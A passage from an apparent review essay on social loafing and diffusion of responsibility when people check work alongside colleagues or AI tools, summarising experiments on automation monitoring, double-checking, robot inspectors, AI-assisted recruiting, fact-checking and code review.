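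The person whose duty was to catch an error is also not always the one who deserves blame for missing it. If it was Ines's job to catch refund errors, and she tested the AI reviewer properly but still missed one, she would have to explain what happened but might deserve no blame. If Oskar noticed something odd in the code and kept quiet, he would deserve some blame even if checking the refund rule was never his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that some writers on computer ethics reject accounts of responsibility centred on blame and punishment, and start instead from the duties that come with a role.

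### What an AI reviewer changes

An AI reviewer can check code and generate an explanation of why it flagged a line. Answering for a harm, as Kiener uses the term, means justifying one's conduct to the people harmed and acknowledging one's part in it. A review tool does neither for a customer or employer who has lost money.

The tool also involves more people, such as the engineers who built the model and the managers who bought it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes responsibility gaps to many people contributing without clear lines of accountability, not to any moral agency in the machine. So when the AI reviewer flags nothing in the refund code, Mara and the tool's developers, not the tool, can be asked to explain why.

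Sometimes the person using the tool cannot judge whether it is right. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* considers a radiologist who defers to an opaque AI system. It proposes that the people involved take on the leftover responsibility themselves, which it calls responsibilization. This works only if someone does take it on, so the volunteer's dilemma could return unless the organisation decides in advance who will.

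In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes a different loss, in which a named person is formally responsible for a judgment that is not really theirs. An AI tool can shape the person's framing and criteria as well as the wording, until nobody can separate the tool's contribution from the person's. Ye calls this "contribution dissolution". If no person or institution is then willing to stand behind the result, Ye calls it an "unowned judgment".

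Ye's main example is academic peer review. A reviewer who uses AI to polish an assessment they formed independently still owns it, but a reviewer who submits AI-generated objections they can't evaluate or defend does not own those objections, even though their name is on the report. An AI-generated criticism can become the reviewer's own if they assess it independently and agree with it. Neither knowing whether a reviewer used AI nor having a complete record of their prompts shows whether they understood and adopted the judgment.

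Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", points at which a person must be able to explain a decision, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. For peer review, these could include the assessment of a paper's novelty and the final recommendation. In the refund case, a checkpoint might have required Oskar to explain why the new limit was correct, and pointing to the AI reviewer's two comments would not have been enough. Ye's position paper doesn't test whether checkpoints work, and if they became a formality, Oskar could complete one as easily as he approved the change.

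### Whom people hold responsible

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a team's error when that person's partner was an AI system than when it was another human. They ran four online experiments with 1,801 participants, who read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team paired a person with either an AI system or a human colleague. Participants then learned that an investigation had blamed the team for an error, with no indication of which member had made it. They rated the person's responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100. In some versions that person was the participant, and in others it was an employee they read about.

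| Study | Participants | Person judged | Error | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, high harm | 602 in both versions | Employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, low harm | | Employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
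| 4, self | 601 in both versions | Self | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4, other | | Employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium. The human's score was higher with an AI partner in every comparison, by 7 to 13 points. Participants in the second study also rated the human as freer to act than the AI, and this difference accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. Feeling threatened by the AI did not explain the effect in the third study, and neither did beliefs about the AI's mental abilities in the fourth.

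The consistency is persuasive, although the researchers did not preregister the studies and all four used bank loans. A bigger problem is that the sliders in the last three studies ran from one teammate to the other, so a participant who held both fully responsible could only choose the middle. A higher score for the human may mean only that people held the AI less responsible than they would have held a colleague, not that they felt more responsible themselves.

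In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied twenty computer science students in ten pairs who already knew each other. The students solved programming problems for 17 minutes in each of three set-ups: alone with an AI assistant, with their partner and one shared assistant, and with their partner while each had a personal assistant. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before applying them.

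| Set-up | Felt responsibility | Share of code written by AI | Average subtasks completed, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone with AI | 2.80 | 23.1% | 1.7 |
| Partner and shared AI | 6.05 | 1.4% | 1.5 |
| Partner and personal AIs | 2.60 | 1.2% | 1.4 |

Several students said they were more careful when their partner could see how they used the AI, and one did not want to seem reliant on it. This may explain why the rating was more than three points higher with the shared assistant than with either alternative. With only 20 students, the exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of AI code when students worked alone ran from 4% to 67%. The differences in completed subtasks were not statistically significant.

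The two papers do not contradict each other. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI and asked about an error that had already happened. Daryanto and colleagues added a human partner to an AI and asked about a duty during the work.

### Why feeling responsible may not mean checking harder

In the programming study, students with personal assistants felt no more responsible than those working alone, yet they used as little AI-written code as the students who shared an assistant. Having a partner may have reduced copying for a reason other than a greater sense of responsibility, such as students talking through their own solutions. Using less AI code also does not mean checking it more carefully, and the study did not measure how many errors the students overlooked.

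The loan scenarios resemble checking even less. The participants knew that an error had occurred and only had to say who was responsible, whereas a reviewer has to decide how hard to look without knowing whether there is an error. Oskar could sincerely accept that he would be fully to blame for missing a refund error and still skim the file because he thinks an error is unlikely. He could also feel strongly responsible, read every line, and miss the error because he has never seen the finance rule. Fear of blame might even lead him to spend his time on comments that prove he took part in the review. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said about responsibility, not what they would do.

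## Laboratory experiments with people who share a checking task

Psychologists have measured how hard people work when they share a task, rather than asking how responsible they feel. They began with emergencies and physical effort, where they identified most of the influences that later researchers tested on people checking work.

### Bystanders, shouting and rope-pulling

Darley and Latané found that 85% of students who believed they alone could hear the seizure reported it before the victim's voice cut out. The share fell to 62% among students who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. The average time to report rose from 52 seconds to 166. The students could not hear one another during the seizure, so each could imagine that someone else had already gone for help.

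Darley and Latané calculated the victim's chance of getting help from anyone in the group, using the same formula that gives the joint detection rate of independent checkers. By the time the victim's voice cut out, this chance was about 85% with one, two or five listeners, so the extra listeners only made up for each person's reluctance. But 45 seconds into the seizure, the chance was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

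The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Afterwards, the students said, wrongly, that knowing about the other listeners had made no difference to what they did. A manager who interviews reviewers after an error gets through could hear similarly sincere but mistaken accounts.

A checker can make a partial effort, unlike a bystander, who either acts or does not. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71% of the sound that their members could have made separately, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%. Poor coordination caused part of that loss, because sound waves can cancel out and people in a group do not all peak at the same moment. In a second experiment, students still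 made less effort when they wrongly believed that others were shouting with them. Ingham and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in blindfolded rope-pullers. Latané and colleagues report that those who believed they had one partner pulled at 90% of their solo strength, and those who believed they had two to six partners pulled at 85%.

Two independent checkers could each do 10% worse and still easily catch more errors than one. But people have more reason to slacken when checking than when shouting, because every shout adds to the noise, while finding an error that a colleague has already found adds nothing. Performance dropped further in one early experiment with a task that resembled checking. Skitka, in *Automation*, reports that Harkins and Szymanski had people spot brief flashes on a screen, and that people made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

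Schimmel and Daniel report that a 1981 study by Williams, Harkins and Latané found less loafing when people expected someone to identify and evaluate their individual work. Cymek reports that Harkins and Petty (1982) found more loafing when people's contributions duplicated each other's, and less on difficult tasks, where people felt needed. In a 1993 meta-analysis, Karau and Williams explained such patterns by proposing that people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about a result they value. Cymek describes the typical amount of loafing as moderate.

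Redundant checking therefore seems prone to diffusion of responsibility, because the checkers duplicate each other's work by design and often nobody knows who missed which error.

### Two people watching one automated plant

Psychologists at Technische Universität Berlin, including Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, tested the prediction in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants simultaneously calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. If the participant opened nothing within five seconds, the diagnosis disappeared.

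In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 participants, nearly all students, monitor an automated system that made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes. Some worked alone. The others shared the task with a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition, and knew that the experimenters would evaluate only the pair's combined result. People working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 diagnoses (78%), while those with a partner each fully checked 84.6 (59%). Pairs covered an average of 125.0 diagnoses (87%), counting any that at least one partner had checked.

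Two people each checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Because they slackened, the pairs lost about half of the 25 extra checks a second person could have provided. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the whole gain, because the difference between the pairs' 125.0 and the solo 112.3 was not statistically significant. But with so few participants, the result is compatible with either a useful gain or none.

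The trend over the session is more worrying than the averages. Solo workers checked slightly more as time went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. Pairs clearly outdid solo workers in the first two of the twelve blocks, but then lost most of their lead. Yet people with partners reported feeling as motivated as solo workers and as responsible for the result.

The automatic system made no mistakes in this experiment, so the researchers could measure effort but not missed failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek measured both. People with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. A pair's combined result was no better than that of one person working alone.

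If partners miss failures independently, a 25% drop in each partner's detection rate cancels the gain from pairing only when a person working alone would find at least about 89% of failures. If a solo worker would find 60%, two partners with that drop would still find about 70% between them. So if the experiment detected no advantage for pairs, either solo workers were already finding nearly everything, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the advantage was too small to detect. In an organisation whose solo checkers miss many failures, a second checker may still help despite loafing.

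Cymek also tested a remedy by telling some of the participants with partners to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. These participants monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs gained an advantage over one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had tried the same remedy with 46 participants and found that it reduced loafing.

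Participants were to get feedback only at the end, so it cannot have taught them anything during the task. Expecting someone to know how well they had done was enough to change their behavior. The experimenters could give the promised feedback because the software logged every click and they knew where every failure was. A company that reviews code has no such log and doesn't know where every error is. It can plant errors and tell each reviewer how many they found, but counting comments or approvals would reward visible activity rather than finding errors.

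### When one person checks after another

Partners in the control room worked in parallel. The results are different, and more varied, when people take turns.

In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek summarises, participants checked a document for errors. The second person to check it spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked it, but did not reduce their effort when the earlier checker was less reliable.

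Bertovic (2016) had participants look for cracks and other flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component. People who expected someone to inspect the images after them found as many flaws as people working alone. In a follow-up, participants were the second inspectors. Some were told that their colleague was highly experienced, and others only that another person had gone first. Both groups did equally well. According to Cymek, the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and both groups noticed this as they worked. Seeing the misses seems to have outweighed what they had been told about the colleague.

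In 2022, Cymek and Manzey again used the chemical plant setting and had participants do a quality-control task alongside two other tasks. When second checkers could not see the first checker's verdicts, neither partner checked less than a person working alone. In a separate experiment, second checkers received highly reliable verdicts that supposedly came from their partner. They verified much less and found fewer defects than people working alone. The first checkers, who knew that a colleague would see their verdicts, did not reduce their checking. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than one person.

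The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the parallel job that only they were responsible for. Doing so might have justified checking less.

### Searching images for rare targets

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same thing happens when people have nothing else to do. Participants searched images of visual noise, modelled on mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring similar-looking Fs. Each image started out blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to sharpen one small area at a time, so the software could record how much of the image each person had uncovered. Only 10% of the 320 images contained targets, with 36 targets in all. A frame around the images changed colour when a participant took longer than about nine seconds per image, but participants did not have to move on.

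The first experiment was blinded and had a final sample of 60 participants. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, that their partner would not see their marks, and that the experimenters would evaluate only the combined result. In fact, the computers were not connected, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining individual participants' data.

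She expected both partners to loaf, but neither did. First inspectors uncovered 89% of the image area, second inspectors 87%, and solo workers 89%. Of every nine targets, solo workers found 3.6, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, differences small enough to be due to chance. Together, the two partners found 6.4 of every nine, or 71%, compared with 40% for solo workers. Over the whole session, a pair found about 11 more targets than a solo worker and raised 3.0 false alarms instead of 1.6.

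Pairs also spent almost twice as long searching, 15.3 seconds per image compared with 8.0. The experiment shows that inspecting the images a second time helps, but Cymek did not test what one person would have found with twice the time, so adding a second person may not be the best way to do it.

The second experiment had a final sample of 57 people. Second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made, but a script had made them. The script marked every target correctly in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, as if a dependable colleague had become tired.

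| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image area uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. They spent only 8% less time than solo workers, which could be chance, so this is not clear evidence of loafing. First inspectors spent 17% more time than solo workers, just short of statistical significance, so much of the gap between partners may exist because first inspectors tried harder when they knew a colleague would see their marks. An AI reviewer that goes first has no such motive, so if a company shows the AI's comments to engineers, any slackening by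 the engineers might not be offset by extra effort from the first checker.

When the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many targets as solo workers. They had kept looking despite long exposure to a flawless partner. If anything, they uncovered slightly more of each image in the last quarter, while the other participants uncovered less as the session went on. They also raised far fewer false alarms than solo workers, which Cymek attributes to a stricter standard for marking anything.

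The second inspectors' ratings suggest that some of them knew they were making less effort. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second inspectors averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale and first inspectors averaged 6.1, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no such gap in the blinded experiment.

Cymek calculated the figures for pairs in this second experiment by combining first and second inspectors, but the second inspectors never saw the real first inspectors' marks, and in the last quarter they saw no marks at all. So the 6.1 targets in the table do not come from pairs in which the second inspector worked from the first one's marked images. The real first inspectors found only about 45% of targets, far fewer than were marked in the script. Cymek suggests that such an unreliable partner might make second inspectors search harder.

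Combined detection in the last quarter was 70% in the blinded experiment and 67% in the unblinded one, so the image experiments give no good reason to prefer either method. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked collaboratively. However, collaborating involves more than seeing a colleague's marks.

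### Two-person flight crews

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka tested the idea with 144 students, who flew a simulated aircraft either alone or in crews of two. An automatic aid announced events and recommended responses. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The other instruments were always right, and the students knew this.

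In *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews and people working alone did not differ significantly on either measure. If two people had each missed events independently at the average rate, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

Loafing could explain the lost advantage, but Skitka did not measure how much each person monitored. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up in time. Both crew members also received the same wrong instructions from the aid, so they were likely to err together. Two engineers who read the same AI comments before looking at the code are in a similar position.

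Skitka tried three other remedies. Telling people they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of mistake and how to prevent them reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. It seems easier to make people doubt an instruction on the screen than to make them look for events that haven't been announced.

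### Why some partners slacken and others do not

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected more errors than one. A year later, however, pairs in Cymek's experiment found far more targets than people working alone.

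One difference is how much the solo workers left undone. They skipped 22% of the diagnoses in the 2016 control-room experiment and missed 60% of the targets in the blinded image experiment. The image experiment therefore left nearly three times as large a share of the work for a partner to do. Cymek recommends double checks when individual performance is far below the level an organisation needs and a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

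That does not explain why individual effort fell in one setting but not in another. Lack of individual evaluation cannot be the whole reason, because the experimenters told both the control-room partners and the blinded image inspectors that only the team's result would count, and only the control-room partners loafed. Having several tasks is not a full explanation either, because Cymek and Manzey's blinded quality checkers did three tasks at once and did not loaf.

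Whether people check at the same time or in turn may matter more than researchers have recognised. When two people work at the same time, one who is busy with the valves can leave a diagnosis unchecked and hope that the partner is looking at it. An inspector who works in turn has their own stack of images to check, and the screen labels the task "first inspection" or "second inspection". This is a guess, since none of these experiments compared parallel and sequential checking of the same material.

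The effect of seeing a partner's results depends on how reliable the partner seems. Second checkers made less effort after a highly reliable colleague in the document and quality-control experiments, but not after a mediocre one in the ultrasound experiment. Oskar's situation in the refund case was closer to following a highly reliable colleague. He saw Ines's approval and two correct comments from the AI reviewer, and nothing on the page showed what either had missed before. Cymek proposes that trainee screeners should work after a colleague who is good but fallible, so that they learn from experience that a second check can find what the first one missed. A company could do something similar by showing reviewers examples of errors that its AI reviewer missed.

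### Small samples and short sessions

Cymek's experiment does not rule out moderate loafing by blinded partners, because she chose her sample size to detect large differences between groups. With about 20 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and loafing in other tasks is typically moderate. Her results make severe loafing unlikely in that setting, and the blinded partners scored slightly higher than the solo workers, but the experiment could easily have missed a 10% drop in effort.

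More than half of the participants in the image experiments were students, with no professional duty to find anything. Each session took about an hour. Targets appeared in one image out of ten, whereas breast cancer appears in three to five of every 1,000 screening cases, so a radiologist can go much longer without finding a cancer. In the 2016 experiment, the gap between partners and solo workers widened within 48 minutes, but this doesn't show whether it would keep widening over months or stabilize as colleagues got to know each other.

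Laboratory experiments could understate or exaggerate loafing in ordinary workplaces. Cymek expects loafing to be stronger there because people feel less observed than in a laboratory, which is plausible. But a student who overlooks a letter E is still paid €20, while a radiologist or pilot who misses something can hurt someone and lose a licence, so professionals may loaf less.

The Berlin experiments also used at most two checkers. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but reliability falls as the team grows, eventually below that of a single operator. Cymek recommends testing a third inspector, since loafing may increase with team size.

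### Giving partners different work

Harkins and Petty's finding on duplicated contributions suggests another remedy, dividing the work so that reviewers don't check the same parts. If Ines checks only the database and Oskar only the refund rule, neither can rely on the other to make up for a careless reading. Karau and Williams's theory also predicts that this would help, because a reviewer's effort is more likely to affect the result when nobody else covers the same part.

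Dividing the work means that only one person checks each part. In the 2016 control-room experiment, partners who shared all the diagnoses covered 87% between them despite their loafing. If each partner had instead been solely responsible for half the diagnoses and had checked at the solo workers' rate of 78%, the pair would have covered only 78%. Dividing the work would have covered more only if it had raised each person's rate above 87%. That could happen, because each partner would have had half as many diagnoses to check in the same time, but it would take an experiment to find out.

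## Experiments in which the other checker is a machine

A machine that checks first won't detect whether the person after it skims, and it can't compete with that person or make up for a lapse. Its output also serves as advice, and following good advice is sensible. So when someone checks less carefully after a machine, it can be hard to tell whether they are loafing or using the machine well.

### A robot that inspects circuit boards

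In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues had students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Participants sharpened blurred images with the mouse, as in Cymek's later experiments. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red squares around the defects. The robot passed a webcam over trays of boards in the same room, but it analysed nothing, and the experimenters had prepared the marks in advance.

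The boards came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot's marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but it missed five defects in the last. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of the board area and searched for about the same time, which fell from roughly 19 to 11 seconds per board with practice. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

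Working with the robot still improved detection. Assuming students left the robot's correct marks in place, a student and the robot together found about 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block, compared with about 19 per block for a student working alone. If students working with the robot had searched as well as those working alone, the total would have been 23.2, so their weaker search left about one more defect in 24 undetected.

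The evidence for the difference of 0.9 defects is fairly weak. It comes from 42 students and five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, and only one advertisement mentioned a robot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Cymek and colleagues tested for differences in time and area only in the first three blocks, before the robot missed anything, though the untested averages for the last block also look similar.

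### Why the robot's partners missed more

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked with the robot may have been "looking but not seeing". They cite a 2012 study by Manzey and others in which people opened the readings that would have exposed an automated system's error, missed the error, and did not know what the readings had shown. If sharing the task caused the students to think less, this was social loafing, even though it did not show up in the time they spent or the area they inspected.

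Complacency could equally explain the result. By the last block, the robot had marked 72 defects correctly and missed none, so its partners had good reason to trust it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of sharing the task from the effect of having a reliable machine. The partners felt as responsible as the solo students did, which fits complacency slightly better, but they may have been unaware of the robot's effect on them, just as Darley and Latané's bystanders were unaware of how other people had affected them.

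The red squares may have drawn attention away from the rest of the board, which could happen even to someone trying as hard as possible. The robot's partners uncovered as much of each board as the solo students, so they did not simply skip the unmarked areas. However, mouse movements cannot show how closely someone looked at an area after sharpening it.

The robot's partners also had less practice. Solo students had found about 58 defects before the last block, while the partners had not yet needed to find any and had little reason to expect an unmarked one. Cymek's 2024 experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because second inspectors did about as well as solo workers once their partner's perfect marks stopped. But inspectors in that experiment could notice the change, because all the marks stopped. The robot still marked 19 of the 24 defects, so there was no sign on the screen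 that it had become less reliable.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), people packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags, sometimes towards their own total and sometimes towards a total shared with a human or robot partner. Sharing a total did not change how many bags people packed or how many mistakes they made, although people who shared with the robot reported making the least effort. Packing, like shouting, gives people less reason to reduce their effort than checking does, because every extra bag adds to the total.

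### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test his model of hiring, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a set level. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told them how accurate their system was. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They judged the first four applications without AI, then practised with their assigned system on eight more, with feedback. The results come from the remaining 32.

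| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

(The figures for the three AI groups add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average without AI.)

The experiment found no clear loafing among recruiters with the 85% system, although Dell'Acqua concludes that they "fell asleep at the wheel". They spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, which could be chance. They did spend nearly 40% less time than recruiters with the 75% system, but almost entirely because that group spent ten seconds longer than recruiters with no AI. The experiment doesn't rule out loafing, since the uncertainty around the estimate allows for a drop of up to about a quarter compared with having no AI.

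The evidence that a worse AI makes a better partner is also thin. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a clearer gap on a ten-point score that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when they were right, but it was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). He attributes most of the weaker system's benefit to experienced recruiters, which is plausible, but the evidence for this comes from still smaller groups. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check but reports consistent results with them included.

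Recruiters who used the 85%-accurate system were right 74% of the time, about 11 points below the system's own accuracy, because they overruled it in the wrong cases. Even those with the near-perfect system followed its advice only about 85% of the time. Trusting the AI too little lowered recruiters' overall accuracy more than any loss of attention did. These averages could still hide a kind of candidate whom the AI judged badly and an alert recruiter would have judged well.

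### Fact-checkers who see an AI's estimate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured effort more directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last updated August 2026). They recruited about 2,000 people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize. For some statements, they saw an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. For others, they saw only the share of all statements that were true. Each participant worked under both conditions, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

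| | Without AI estimate | With AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Said they used an outside source | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the search link | 42% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Effort fell by 8% to 11%, depending on the measure, but accuracy rose. Participants reduced their effort mainly when the AI was confident. They spent seven seconds less on a statement when they could see that the AI rated it more than 75% likely to be true, but only one second less when its estimate was between 25% and 75%, and that one-second difference could be due to chance. This looks more like reliance on good advice than a general drop in effort.

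Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much the lost effort damaged participants' own judgement, apart from what the AI contributed. Across all statements, the loss was about 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. For statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, it was 2.7 points. Participants may have accepted that these statements were false without looking for evidence, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

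As in the hiring experiment, people would have done slightly better by following the AI. GPT-4o alone was right about 73.3% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. (An earlier study of professional radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found distrust of the AI instead.)

Dividing the statements worked better than having people recheck everything. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, accuracy reached 74.9%. It was almost the same, 74.7%, when people could not see the AI's estimates for their share, so most of the benefit came from giving people the statements the AI was unsure about. This arrangement depends on the AI identifying where it is unsure. The AI reviewer in the refund case did not do this because it had never received the rule.

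The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Agarwal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was 86.4% accurate with web search. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's estimates and made every decision themselves. This assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as participants did to GPT-4o's, but people may overrule a model less if they know it is better.

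### Programmers who start from an AI review

Unlike recruiters and fact-checkers, who make one yes-or-no decision per item, code reviewers have to find an unknown number of errors, and an AI reviewer's comments may affect where they look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in small programs, ranging from repeated code to faulty logic, and analysed 72 reviews. Developers worked without an AI review, started from a GPT-4 review, or started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

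| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

Developers who started from the GPT-4 review reported more problems but did not find more of the planted ones. They kept 89% of the AI's points on average, and two independent developers rated the AI's additional findings as less serious than the planted problems. GPT-4 missed some serious errors, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

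The GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached 71%. They reached 50%, so they found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with medians. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, in which case even a fully attentive developer would have fallen short of 71%.

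Developers who were given an AI review did not save time, so there is little sign that they made less effort overall. They may even have been slower, since reading and verifying the AI's comments takes time, though the differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues found that these developers tended to comment on the same parts of the code as the AI, while reviewers without an AI review varied more in where they looked. Two developers who start from the same AI comments may therefore overlap more than two who start from scratch, which would make the second developer less useful even if neither makes less effort.

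Developers given the complete review still looked for other problems. That review contained four points on average, and the final reviews contained 9.6, so developers added more than five of their own. They would have added few or none if they had left the job to the machine.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a large effect. The GPT-4 result is consistent with the odds of finding a planted problem having halved or doubled. Current AI reviewers also find more problems than GPT-4 did. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the developer has submitted comments, which would protect the developer's independent search. They did not test this, and a developer who knows that an AI review is coming could still put in less effort.

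### Two or more people and an AI

In the refund case, two people and an AI reviewed the same code. Few experiments have studied this arrangement, and most recent work on groups with AI is about discussion or producing ideas rather than finding errors.

Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas with a chatbot. They conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to develop their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three ways of displaying an AI agent that joined discussions between two people. The person with the stronger preferences reported less loafing when the agent appeared as an equal member of a round table than in the other two arrangements,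 while the other person's ratings did not change. Participants rated their own effort, and the circuit-board experiment gives reason to distrust such ratings.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed how human teammates interacted with each other, including what they paid attention to together. An AI reviewer could therefore affect how Ines and Oskar work with each other as well as how each of them reads the code. The experiments did not study error checking, so they don't show whether a change in shared attention would lead to more missed errors or fewer.

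Two other studies come closer to checking. *Algorithmic Loafing and Mitigation Strategies in Human-AI Teams* describes experiments in which 239 people made criminal justice decisions with a machine's advice. In some conditions, an outside human also approved the decisions. Accuracy was usually similar across conditions, but when the machine was wrong, people who saw only an explanation of its advice were better at overruling it, and people in conditions designed to encourage loafing did badly. Measuring only average accuracy could have missed these differences. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) cites a study that compared groups with individuals who used AI to assess the risk that defendants would reoffend. Such a comparison can show the effect of group size when AI is present, but not whether AI changes that effect.

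*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that varied both whether people worked alone or in pairs and whether they used AI. Participants were developing product ideas, however, and in that kind of work a partner's contribution is visible and useful, whereas nobody can see an error that two reviewers have both missed.

### Designs that separate loafing from reliance

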